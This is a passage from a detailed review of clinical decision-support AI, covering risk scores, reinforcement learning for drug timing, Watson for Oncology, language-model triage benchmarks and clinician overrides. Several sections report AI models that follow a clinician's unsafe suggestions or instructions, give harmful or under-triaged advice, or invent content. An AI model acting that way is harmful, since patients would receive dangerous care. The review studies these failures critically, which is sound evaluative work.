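The AUROC rises because withholding treatment widens the gap in survival between the two groups. A hospital that monitored only this figure would conclude that the model had improved.

A calibration check would reveal the change, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But if the developer then retrained the model on the new records, it would predict 20% and pass the check, while the patients still went without treatment.

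Calibration is a limited test of usefulness. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting like this one, a model can stay perfectly calibrated once in use only if it changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. Some loss of accuracy may be a good sign, because successful treatment can also make predictions wrong.

Their proof covers only a single yes-or-no characteristic and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one, so results in real hospitals will be less clear-cut. In simulations of the same setting, though, some harmful models had a rising AUROC even when treatment effects were not extreme, and the rise was sometimes more than 0.1.

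The danger depends on how the hospital uses the prediction. A sepsis alert directs more care to patients with a poor outlook, and if that care helps them, the prediction becomes less accurate. The risk is greater when scores help ration scarce or burdensome treatment, such as ventilators in a pandemic. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomising clinicians to work with or without the model and comparing their patients' outcomes. They also advise developers to estimate treatment effects directly when the purpose is to choose a treatment.

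### Learning when to give a drug

In septic shock, sepsis lowers a patient's blood pressure so much that drugs are needed to maintain it. Doctors start with norepinephrine and decide again every hour whether to add vasopressin, but no trial has established the best time to add it. Reinforcement learning is a method for finding a rule for such a series of decisions. The software normally learns by trial and error, but it cannot experiment on patients, so researchers train it on records of what doctors did.

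The best-known early example is the AI Clinician, published in 2018, which recommended doses of intravenous fluids and blood pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. Past patients died least often when their doctors had given doses close to its recommendations. But the same pattern could appear if the software just recommended ordinary doses, because doctors give unusually large doses mostly to patients who are already dying.

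Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, applied reinforcement learning to the timing of vasopressin. They trained a model on 3,608 patients at five California hospitals and divided each patient's stay into hours, up to a maximum of 120. Each hour has three parts:

- **State:** the patient's condition, including vital signs, blood results, support for failing organs and the current dose of norepinephrine.
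- **Action:** start vasopressin or don't.
- **Reward:** a score that combines death in hospital with changes in blood pressure, lactate, organ failure and norepinephrine dose.

In general, reinforcement learning estimates the value of an action from its immediate reward and what is likely to follow:

value of an action = expected reward now + 0.99 × expected value of the best action in the next hour

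The software starts with rough values and updates them repeatedly from the recorded hours. The resulting rule chooses whichever action has the higher value. The hourly discount factor of 0.99 makes a reward 24 hours away count for 79% as much as one now. Because the calculation assumes that the best-looking action will be taken at every later step, it can favour an action that a few patients happened to do well on.

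Kalimouttou and colleagues then compared the rule with what doctors had done for 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals.

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors' decisions matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, range 0.73 to 0.91). If that difference reflects the effect of vasopressin, hospitals should use the drug almost three times as often. But no doctor in the study was following the rule, so the result depends on comparing patients whose treatment happened to match it with patients whose treatment did not.

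#### Why it is hard to test a rule on old records

One of the study's methods, weighted importance sampling, estimates how patients would have fared under the rule by giving more weight to those whose treatment matched it. Suppose the rule would start vasopressin in a certain kind of patient, but doctors did so in only one in ten. That patient gets a weight of ten, to represent all ten. If the patient's treatment also matched an equally unusual recommendation in the next hour, the weight would rise to 100.

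The longer the stay, the fewer patients have treatment that matches the rule throughout, so the estimate can depend on a handful of people. If doctors agreed with a rule 90% of the time in each hour, only 8% of patients would match it for a whole day, and about three in a million would match it for all 120 hours. In the vasopressin study, doctors started the drug in 2,362 patients for whom the rule also recommended it, but the timing matched to the hour in only 338 of them (14%). Overall, the estimates favoured the rule, but in the smallest test group, 628 patients from the California hospitals, the uncertainty range extended from a large advantage for the rule to a large advantage for the doctors.

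The 19% figure comes from a different method, which compares decisions hour by hour and adjusts for the patient's recorded condition. It needs fewer complete matches, but it can be confounded. The records did not include the source of the infection or how quickly doctors dealt with it, for example by draining an abscess. Doctors who start vasopressin promptly may also be watching the patient more closely. Kalimouttou and colleagues mention such vigilance as one way the rule might improve outcomes, but the benefit would then come from the attention rather than the timing of the drug.

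A hidden factor could explain the whole result if it raised both the chance of following the rule and the risk of death by about 46%. A factor that strong is plausible in septic shock, where an untreated source of infection can easily be fatal.

The result also changed with technical choices that have no obviously correct setting:

| Version of the analysis | Odds ratio for death |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.81 (0.73–0.91) |
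| Discount of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 0.91 (0.79–1.11) |
| Two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps | Not statistically significant |
| Equal weight for every part of the reward | Not statistically significant |

Randomised trials give another reason for doubt. In the vasopressin study, patients whose treatment followed the rule had 53% lower odds of needing dialysis or similar treatment. The Bottom Line's *OVISS* reports that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in deaths and little improvement in kidney problems. Those trials did not test this rule, and one hinted at a benefit in less severe shock, which would fit starting the drug sooner. But such a large effect on the kidneys, from a drug that did little for them in trials, looks more like confounding than a benefit of better timing.

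The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* discusses another 2025 study of patient records and concludes that the severity of shock affects outcomes more than any fixed time limit for starting the drug, though early vasopressin is still reasonable for carefully selected patients. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care doctor quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, said the reinforcement learning study did not establish that the method makes these decisions better than clinicians do. The rule is worth testing in randomised trials, which Kalimouttou and colleagues themselves call for before anyone uses it at the bedside.

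### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology relied more on experts than on patient records. According to *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (2026), its knowledge came mainly from American cancer guidelines and specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The system sorted possible treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended".

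Most of the published evidence on Watson for Oncology comes from studies that compared its advice with the decisions of hospital cancer teams. The 2026 review found 26 studies of Watson, in which agreement ranged from 23% to 96%. Agreement was generally lower for older patients, advanced cancers and hospitals with limited access to the recommended treatments. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients and also measured agreement.

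Agreement between Watson and the team is a poor test of safety because all disagreements count the same, whether Watson recommended an equally good drug or a treatment that could kill the patient. High agreement may only mean that Watson repeats what the team would have done, including the team's mistakes.

The claim that Watson gave dangerous advice comes from the press. In July 2018, the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM slides that cited "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations", according to KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*. IBM Watson Health's deputy chief health officer had presented the slides in June and July 2017, according to Healthcare Dive. Nextgov's *IBM Watson AI Recommended Unsafe Cancer Treatments* (2018) describes a case in which a patient was already bleeding severely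 and Watson recommended a drug that can cause fatal bleeding.

STAT also reported that doctors and IBM researchers had trained Watson on hypothetical cases instead of real patients' data, although IBM had insisted that Watson's advice relied on real data. IBM responded that the report was out of date, according to HealthExec. The report may not describe later versions, but IBM's response does not contradict the examples in the slides.

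Morris (2018), in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*, writes that no patients were harmed, whereas Healthcare Dive, citing STAT, writes only that none died. A wrong cancer drug can do serious harm without killing anyone, so a report of no deaths does not support the claim that no one was harmed. The press reports are good evidence that IBM knew of unsafe recommendations, but they do not establish how common these were or whether any doctor followed one.

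### Testing treatment recommenders in trials

Researchers have tested PETRUSHKA, a tool for choosing antidepressants, in a randomised trial. It uses prediction models built from the records of patients with depression in English general practices and from earlier randomised trials of antidepressants, according to *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression*. It also takes into account which side effects the patient most wants to avoid. A patient who worries about weight gain might therefore get a different ranking of drugs from one who worries about insomnia, even if their symptoms are the same. The patient and clinician then discuss the ranking and choose a drug together.

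*A decision support system to personalize antidepressant treatment* (Cipriani, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 540 adults with major depression to the tool or to usual care at 47 sites in Brazil, Canada and the UK. The main outcome was whether patients stopped treatment for any reason within eight weeks.

HMP Global Learning Network's *Decision tool reduces antidepressant dropout major depressive disorder* reports that 17% of patients stopped taking their antidepressant with the decision tool, compared with 27% under usual care, or one fewer for every ten who used it. Open Minds' *Personalized Antidepressant Treatment Reduced Discontinuation In Major Depressive Disorder (17% vs. 27%)* reports that 9% stopped because of side effects with the tool and 16% without it. Side effects therefore account for about seven percentage points of the ten-point difference,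 as one would expect when patients can say which ones they want to avoid.

The trial's main outcome was stopping treatment, and patients can stay on a drug without getting better, so the trial gives weaker evidence that the tool relieves depression. HMP Global Learning Network reports that depression and anxiety also improved more with the tool by 24 weeks. However, patients who discussed the tool's ranking with their clinician knew that their drug had been matched to them and may have expected more from it, which could have affected both how they felt and whether they continued.

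It also leaves open whether the prediction models contributed anything, since asking patients about side effects might have had the same result. Cipriani told ConsultantLive (*PETRUSHKA tool improves antidepressant continuation*) that separating the two effects would take a larger trial with a different design, such as a factorial one. In a factorial trial, some patients would get only the predictions, some only the questions about preferences, some both and some neither. If the questions alone worked as well as the full tool, clinics could ask them without buying software.

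*A precision medicine trial of bupropion and sertraline for major depressive disorder* (2026) tested more directly whether matching patients to drugs improves their outcomes. The researchers developed models that used biological and behavioural markers to predict who would respond to each antidepressant. The models had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.86 on the data used to build them. The researchers then assigned new patients to a drug that either did or did not fit their markers, and found no significant difference in outcomes between the two groups.

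About 71% of patients with favourable markers for both drugs responded to treatment, compared with 43% of those with favourable markers for neither. One explanation is that the markers identify people likely to improve on either drug, so they would help predict recovery but not choose a treatment. The study describes its result as a 66.8% boost in response rate, but that figure compares different kinds of patients, so it does not measure the effect of using the markers to choose a drug.

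## Treatment and triage advice from language models

A doctor treating the 71-year-old man with pneumonia could ask an assistant built on a large language model, "His blood pressure is falling and he is allergic to penicillin. What should I change?" The assistant might suggest fluids, a different antibiotic and a call to intensive care. A risk score cannot provide such advice, but errors in a written plan are harder to count and control than errors in a score.

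### How an assistant differs from a risk score

A risk score is a fixed formula, so the same data always give the same number. A language model writes its answer one word fragment at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next fragment, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. Two doctors who type the same question may therefore get different treatment plans.

Running the model several times and keeping only the steps that appear in most answers removes some errors. If a model recommends a harmful drug in 20% of independent runs, the drug will appear in at least three of five answers only 6% of the time. But if the model recommends it in 80% of runs, the drug will pass the vote 94% of the time. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) covers 21 models that were given a clinician's harmful suggestion before giving their own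 advice. For 10 of the models, a majority vote would have removed every potentially fatal step they repeated. The other 11 repeated at least one such step too consistently for a vote to remove it.

An assistant also has no numerical threshold to adjust, whereas a hospital can lower a sepsis alert threshold from 60 to 50 and count the extra alerts. Developers who want an assistant to issue alerts have to describe in words what should trigger them. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, included in its instructions to the model examples of notes that deserve a red, yellow or green signal. In early tests, gaps in patients' histories set off too many red alerts, so the staff made the instructions more lenient.

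Asking a model how confident it is does not reliably identify its triage errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 95.6% of the chatbots' 1,665 confidence ratings were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies that they under-triaged. If clinicians had checked only the answers with lower ratings, they would have caught none of the 23.

Assistants can also err by leaving out a step the patient needs. For example, the plan for the man with pneumonia might change his antibiotic but not mention testing his blood for bacteria. If every sentence in the plan is correct, a doctor who checks only what is written will find nothing wrong.

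### Why a citation does not guarantee the advice

Many AI assistants for clinicians use retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a collection of articles and guidelines for passages related to the clinician's question, then gives the question and the passages to a language model. The model writes an answer based on the passages, often with citations.

An assistant that searches clinical guidelines before answering can use guidelines newer than its training data, and the doctor can check the source. But the search may miss the most relevant guideline or return an outdated one. The model may also add a claim that the retrieved passage does not contain, and the citation beside it will look the same as any other.

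Advice can be bad even when its citation is accurate. An assistant may correctly quote a guideline's usual dose of an antibiotic, but that dose may be dangerous for a patient whose kidneys are failing. Checking citations also doesn't reveal steps that the assistant left out.

### The NOHARM benchmark

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured both harmful advice and omissions. The latest version of the benchmark, from 2026, has 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists in ten fields. The team listed 4,249 actions a doctor might plausibly take in these cases, and three physicians rated each from 1 to 9. A model makes an error if it recommends an action rated 3 or lower, or leaves out one rated 7 or higher. An error counts as potentially severe only if all three physicians rated it so.

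In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer had reacted badly to an infusion of nivolumab, and her next dose was due in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised withholding the drug and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving the next dose more slowly, with other drugs to reduce the reaction.

The main analysis covered 20 language models and four widely used retrieval tools for clinicians. Potentially severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, and more than 80% of them were omissions. Doing nothing would have been a potentially severe error in 37% of cases, so the worst model reduced the rate of such errors by only about a third and the best by more than 90%.

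The retrieval tools made the fewest severe errors, but Wu and colleagues did not check the tools' citations, so it is unclear whether the cited sources supported the advice. Clinical products scored lower when testers typed in a subset of the cases by hand than they did in automated tests. The two rounds took place at different times, which may explain some of the gap, but clinicians may be getting worse advice than the main results suggest.

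The benchmark probably overstates omissions somewhat. Another language model graded the advice and often counted a step as missing when it was only implied. Many omissions also involved follow-up or counselling, which a doctor might add without being told. Severe omissions are more worrying, because all three physicians thought omitting the step could cause severe harm.

The team tested how stable the advice was by making ten variants of each case, changing details that specialists said should not affect the recommendations, such as an unrelated past illness. Every model did worse on the variants, though the retrieval tools' performance fell less than that of the general models. A hospital that tests an assistant on one tidy description of each case will therefore probably overestimate how well it works on real notes.

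Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 American doctors each wrote plans for six of the cases. Doctors wrote higher-scoring plans when they had access to GPT-5.4 than when they used conventional references. Those plans still scored lower than plans from leading models alone, partly because doctors left out useful steps that GPT-5.4 had suggested. The study measured the quality of written plans, not patient outcomes. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 with newer models.

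### Right diagnosis, harmful decisions

NOHARM gives the model all the information about a patient at once, but in a hospital that information arrives over several days. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replayed 300 cases in stages. At each stage, the model was given only the results available by then and had to choose tests, treatments and whether to send the patient home. Clinicians rated the potential harm of every decision in a sample of these replays.

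| Source of cases | Cases | Paths to an acceptable final diagnosis that included a potentially harmful decision |
|---|---|---|
| Heart patients at a Chinese teaching hospital | 96 | 55.2% (range 42.9–66.9%) |
| Heart patients in MIMIC-IV, a US database | 96 | 76.2% (59.5–87.5%) |
| ASCENT, a public set of written cases | 108 | 39.6% (25.8–55.3%) |

A decision counted as "potentially harmful" if following it would have risked moderate or severe harm. In the Chinese cases, the most common failure was omitting an urgent step, and the second most common was settling on a diagnosis too early.

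These percentages are higher than NOHARM's partly because each path contains several decisions. If each of four decisions independently had a 20% chance of being potentially harmful, 59% of paths would include at least one such decision. Chen and colleagues also count moderate harm, while the NOHARM figures above count only severe harm.

The researchers tested different systems on the American and Chinese cases, so the table does not show that the software was more dangerous for American patients than for Chinese ones. The systems tested on the Chinese cases included GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Because of restrictions on the use of MIMIC-IV data, the researchers tested the American cases only on systems they could run themselves, all of which used smaller models from 2024 and 2025.

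GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of the Chinese cases, but 35.2% of the paths to those diagnoses included a potentially harmful decision. It therefore reached an acceptable diagnosis without such a decision in only about 59% of cases. Chen and colleagues didn't test its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, but used it to help check the ratings. They also didn't rate the patients' own doctors, so the results don't show whether the doctors made safer decisions.

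Even clinicians find it difficult to judge potential harm. When ten of them rated the same 50 errors, their agreement on which were potentially harmful was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). NOHARM reports much higher agreement, 95.5%, but it counts ratings of 7, 8 and 9 as agreement, although these stand for mild, moderate and severe harm from an omission. Small differences in either study's harm rates should therefore carry little weight.

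Chen and colleagues also tested whether feedback could get the software to make safe decisions again. Telling it only that its decision was wrong fixed 24.8% of errors by the next stage, while explaining the problem and the right action fixed 73.6%. However, the software went on to make a new, unrelated and potentially harmful decision in 30.2% of cases after feedback with an explanation, compared with 19.7% after feedback without one.

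One possible reason is that the software keeps applying a correction after the patient's condition has changed. For example, a doctor might tell it on Monday to withhold a drug because the patient's kidneys are failing, and it might wrongly continue to withhold the drug on Wednesday, after the kidneys have recovered.

### Following unsafe instructions

A model that can identify the right treatment may still comply with a dangerous request. Researchers led by Mount Sinai tested this with 20 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Market Business News reports that the test used 601 cases, of which 501 were synthetic variants of 50 templates and 100 came from MIMIC-IV. The models had to choose between safe and potentially harmful actions after receiving an unsafe instruction.

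The 20 models chose a harmful action 16.6% of the time. Short reminders to verify the request or refer it to someone else reduced this to 10.1%, and 19 models improved. Adding a reminder takes little effort, so hospitals have good reason to try it, but about six in ten of the harmful choices remained.

The researchers also ran the same questions repeatedly, in groups of ten runs. In 80.4% of the groups, all ten answers fell into the same category. In some of the others, the model switched between safe and harmful answers, so a hospital that tests each question only once could approve an assistant that later answers it dangerously.

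The study used prepared multiple-choice questions and does not estimate how often hospital software gives harmful advice. A doctor writing to an assistant may give it more context or never ask for anything so dangerous.

### ChatGPT Health: advice without a clinician

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 as a consumer product. It advises people directly, with no clinician to check the answer, so it is not the kind of clinical decision support that hospitals use. Its errors are still relevant because they show how a language model can misjudge urgency.

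In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues wrote 60 descriptions of patients and tested each under 16 conditions, for 960 responses. The conditions varied details such as the patient's race and sex. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department. In the main analysis, 33 of its 64 responses about emergencies (51.6%) under-triaged the patient, advising them to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

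Those 64 responses cover only two medical situations, each described with and without test results. A further analysis covered four better-known emergencies.

| Emergency | Under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Severe asthma attack, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Severe asthma attack, with test results | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 |
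| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 128 |

Across all six emergencies, the rate was 17%. Both this figure and the 51.6% depend on which conditions the researchers chose, so neither is a good estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general. The asthma result is still strong evidence of a specific danger. ChatGPT Health identified a warning sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, but treated it as less serious partly because he could still speak in full sentences.

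Diabetic ketoacidosis is a buildup of acids in the blood that can become fatal. The product did worse on this condition when given test results, perhaps because the numbers looked mild. A clinician would send the patient to hospital even if the results were not yet alarming, because the condition can worsen quickly.

Irrelevant information also affected a safety feature. When a 27-year-old reported thoughts of taking a lot of pills, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses. When the researchers added normal laboratory results, it appeared in none, although such results do not indicate a person's risk of suicide.

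*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), a reply that includes a partial replication, argues that the test contributed to the errors. Ramaswamy and colleagues required a single letter from A to D and told the product not to ask questions. In ordinary use, it might ask how breathless the patient is, or advise seeing a doctor tomorrow but going to hospital at once if breathing gets harder. The test would reduce that advice to C (see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours).

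The format may well have made borderline answers look worse, but it is unlikely to explain the whole problem, because all 128 of the product's responses about better-known emergencies were correct in the same kind of test. Real users may also describe their symptoms less clearly than the researchers did. OpenAI can change the underlying model without changing the product's name, so the result may not apply to the current version.

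### Results from patients in Kenya

Penda Health's clinics provide some of the best evidence from real care. Clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a one-year internship, see most of the patients. Penda added an assistant called AI Consult to its record system in 2024. All the studies below used GPT-4o, which is now several generations behind OpenAI's newest models.

In the first version, clinicians pressed a button to ask for advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. They found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), and 67 of these were at least partly reflected in the final notes. The most common problems were recommending unsuitable drugs and omitting a critical possible diagnosis. Follow-up found no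 patients harmed as a result.

Clinicians' initial notes raised safety concerns in 547 visits, and the assistant's advice at least partly reduced the risk in 118 of these. Invented or inaccurate information appeared in 3.4% of responses. For example, the assistant interpreted "FGC", the clinicians' abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision.

An earlier internal check by Penda found no unsafe responses among 100 visits. If the true rate had been 7.8%, the chance of finding none would have been about 1 in 3,000, so the independent physicians probably used a stricter standard. This is a good reason not to rely only on a clinic's own safety review.

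#### A safety net in the background

Penda redesigned the assistant in January 2025 to check the notes automatically as the clinician works. A green signal means no concern, yellow offers optional advice, and red requires the clinician to read a warning before continuing. This makes clinicians less likely to miss useful advice because they didn't know to ask for it.

Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without this version of the assistant across 39,849 visits. Physicians who rated the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the assistant. It prevented roughly one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14.

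The study was not randomised, and several of its authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. The assistant prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, which could make their care look better even if they treated patients the same way. When the clinics called patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the assistant group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

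#### The randomised trial

A later trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the assistant. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 9,691 patients enrolled between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or unsuitable prescription.

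| | With assistant | Without assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the assistant (odds ratio 0.77, range 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment reversed the direction of the raw result, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with the assistant and 24 saw one without it. A clinic with sicker patients could therefore distort the raw comparison.

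The researchers estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer treatment failures and one more per 1,000 patients. They designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. An effect on hospital admissions or deaths would be even harder to detect. Simulations after the trial suggested that finding a modest difference in these outcomes would take more than 100,000 patients.

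Clinicians with the assistant wrote better notes. In 2,000 visits that experts reviewed, they were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. But the trial found no clear difference in whether they prescribed antibiotics correctly, or in how often they diagnosed and treated high blood pressure. The better notes are therefore weak evidence that patients received better treatment.

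The reviewers rated 4.2% of 1,000 red alerts as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. They attributed none of the trial's 33 hospital admissions and deaths to the assistant, but a trial of this size could miss a rare harm. The trial also excluded patients who needed immediate emergency treatment, so it provides little evidence about how the assistant would perform in the kinds of emergency that ChatGPT Health misjudged.

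## How clinicians follow, ignore and override advice

All of these systems leave the final decision to a clinician, who is supposed to catch the software's mistakes. Hospitals and developers often treat this check as the main safeguard. But clinicians can also reject good advice, so their review improves accuracy only if they correct more errors than they add.

### When a clinician improves on the software

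Advice can be right or wrong, and a clinician can follow or override it. This table shows the four possible combinations for 1,000 hypothetical recommendations, of which 900 are right.

| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | 855 correct decisions | 45 new errors |
| Advice is wrong | 55 errors reach the patient | 45 errors corrected |

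If *p* is the probability that the advice is right, *a* is the share of right advice that clinicians follow, and *b* is the share of wrong advice that they correct, then:

joint accuracy = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

In the table, *p* is 0.90, *a* is 0.95 and *b* is 0.45. Joint accuracy is 0.855 + 0.045 = 0.90, the same as the software alone. These clinicians would improve on the software only if they corrected more than 45% of its errors. In general, *b* has to exceed *p*(1 − *a*) / (1 − *p*).

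The more accurate the software is, the harder it is for clinicians to improve on its advice, because they have fewer errors to correct and more good advice to reject by mistake. Suppose clinicians always follow 95% of right advice. If the software is right 70% of the time, they need to correct 12% of its errors to match its accuracy. If it is right 95% of the time, they need to correct 95% of its errors. If it is right 97% of the time, their decisions would be less accurate than its advice even if they corrected every error.

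The formula gives all errors equal weight, although missing a cardiac arrest is far worse than sending an unnecessary ambulance. A doctor who overrides wrong advice may also still make an error, for example by replacing one unsuitable drug with another. A hospital that would otherwise have no software should also compare the joint accuracy with that of clinicians working alone.

#### Real values for the formula

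Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, provide enough detail to calculate *a* and *b*. They asked 46 dermatology doctors to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors first answered alone, then saw an answer with citations from a language-model assistant called CORA and could change their minds. The published results imply these counts:

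| | Doctor's final answer right | Doctor's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right (644) | 577 | 67 |
| CORA wrong (92) | 31 | 61 |

The doctors were right in 71% of cases alone and 83% with CORA, but CORA alone was right in 87.5%. With CORA, the doctors were right in 90% of the cases where it was right and 34% of those where it was wrong. To improve on CORA, they would have needed to correct 73% of its errors.

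In 61 of the 67 cases where a doctor ended up wrong despite good advice, the doctor had started with a wrong answer and did not switch to CORA's. Doctors therefore lost more accuracy by ignoring good advice than they regained by correcting bad advice.

Exam-style questions probably overstate the software's accuracy. The same assistant, running on a model from the same family, answered only 62% of open-ended questions about recent case reports correctly. At that accuracy, doctors with the same *a* would need to correct only 17% of errors, so the doctors in the study would have been more accurate than the software if their habits stayed the same. Whether a clinician adds accuracy therefore depends partly on how well the software works on the hospital's own patients.

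### Good advice that clinicians ignore

Clinicians override most medication alerts. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites reviews in which override rates ranged from 46% to 96%. An override rate alone cannot establish that clinicians are careless or that the alerts are useless, though people often use these figures as evidence for one or the other.

An override rate alone does not measure how well doctors respond to warnings. Suppose two hospitals each show 100 drug warnings, ten of which should change the prescription. Doctors at the first hospital act on those ten and override the other 90. Doctors at the second act on ten useless warnings and override the rest, including all ten useful ones. Both hospitals have an override rate of 90%, so someone has to check whether the overridden warnings were correct to tell them apart. At the lower of the two Deterioration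 Index thresholds discussed earlier, 94% of alerts were false, so a team that judged every alert correctly would have dismissed 94% of them.

Alert fatigue is more worrying than a high override rate because it affects useful alerts too. A doctor who reads a warning and rejects it has made a judgement, but the record may show the same click when a doctor closes a warning unread. Singh and colleagues cite research linking alert fatigue to heavy workloads and repeated exposure to the same alerts.

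#### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

A randomised trial at Copenhagen's emergency call centre tested what happens when clinicians receive alerts that are more sensitive than their own judgement. The software analysed each call and estimated the probability of cardiac arrest every second. When the estimate crossed a threshold, the trial randomised whether the dispatcher, a nurse or paramedic, saw an alert.

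Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, analysed 654 confirmed arrests that the software had detected. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of them with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They took about 1.7 minutes either way, although the alert appeared about 20 seconds before that.

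Across all the calls it processed, the software caught more arrests than the dispatchers but also raised many more false alarms:

| | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| PPV | 17.8% | 55.8% |

Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts. That probably explains part of the trial's result, but dispatchers already recognised 90.5% of these arrests unaided. Alerts could therefore add at most 9.5 percentage points, less than the 10-point difference the researchers had planned the trial around. A rough calculation from the counts gives a range from about 2 points worse to 7 points better with alerts, so a modest benefit remains possible.

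The dispatchers also had good reason to doubt the alerts, since more than four in five were false. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the software gave no reasons for its alerts, so a dispatcher could not quickly tell which to believe. If dispatchers had obeyed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or 28 for each extra arrest recognised.

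The extra journeys might be worthwhile, because early resuscitation can save a life and they would have increased such dispatches by only 2.7%. But the call centre should decide in advance whether to use ambulances this way, instead of leaving the decision to each dispatcher during a call.

#### Unused advice from language models

Doctors can also fail to benefit from advice they are free to request. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources.

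Later trials had better results. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors who used GPT-4 in a 2025 trial scored higher on decisions about patient care, though they took longer. In a 2026 trial, AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors with AI still did not clearly outperform the AI alone. These trials used written cases, which contain the facts a model needs. A doctor at the bedside can notice things that nobody has typed in, so the trials may underestimate what doctors add.

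### Wrong advice that clinicians follow

Researchers can measure automation bias by giving clinicians deliberately wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
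|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If these rates apply to the last 40 mammograms, inexperienced radiologists were about 62% accurate with the suggestions, below the 70% accuracy of the suggestions alone. Very experienced radiologists were about 71% accurate, but even they were wrong in more than half of the cases with a wrong suggestion. A real product might not gain radiologists' complete trust and then be wrong 30% of the time, so the study is better evidence that automation bias exists than of how much harm it causes in practice.

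Flawed advice from language models can also worsen doctors' diagnostic reasoning. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 doctors could consult ChatGPT about six invented patients. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received some with serious errors that the researchers had inserted. About 70% of doctors in both groups consulted it, and those who received flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. All of the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

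#### Citations that appear to support a wrong answer

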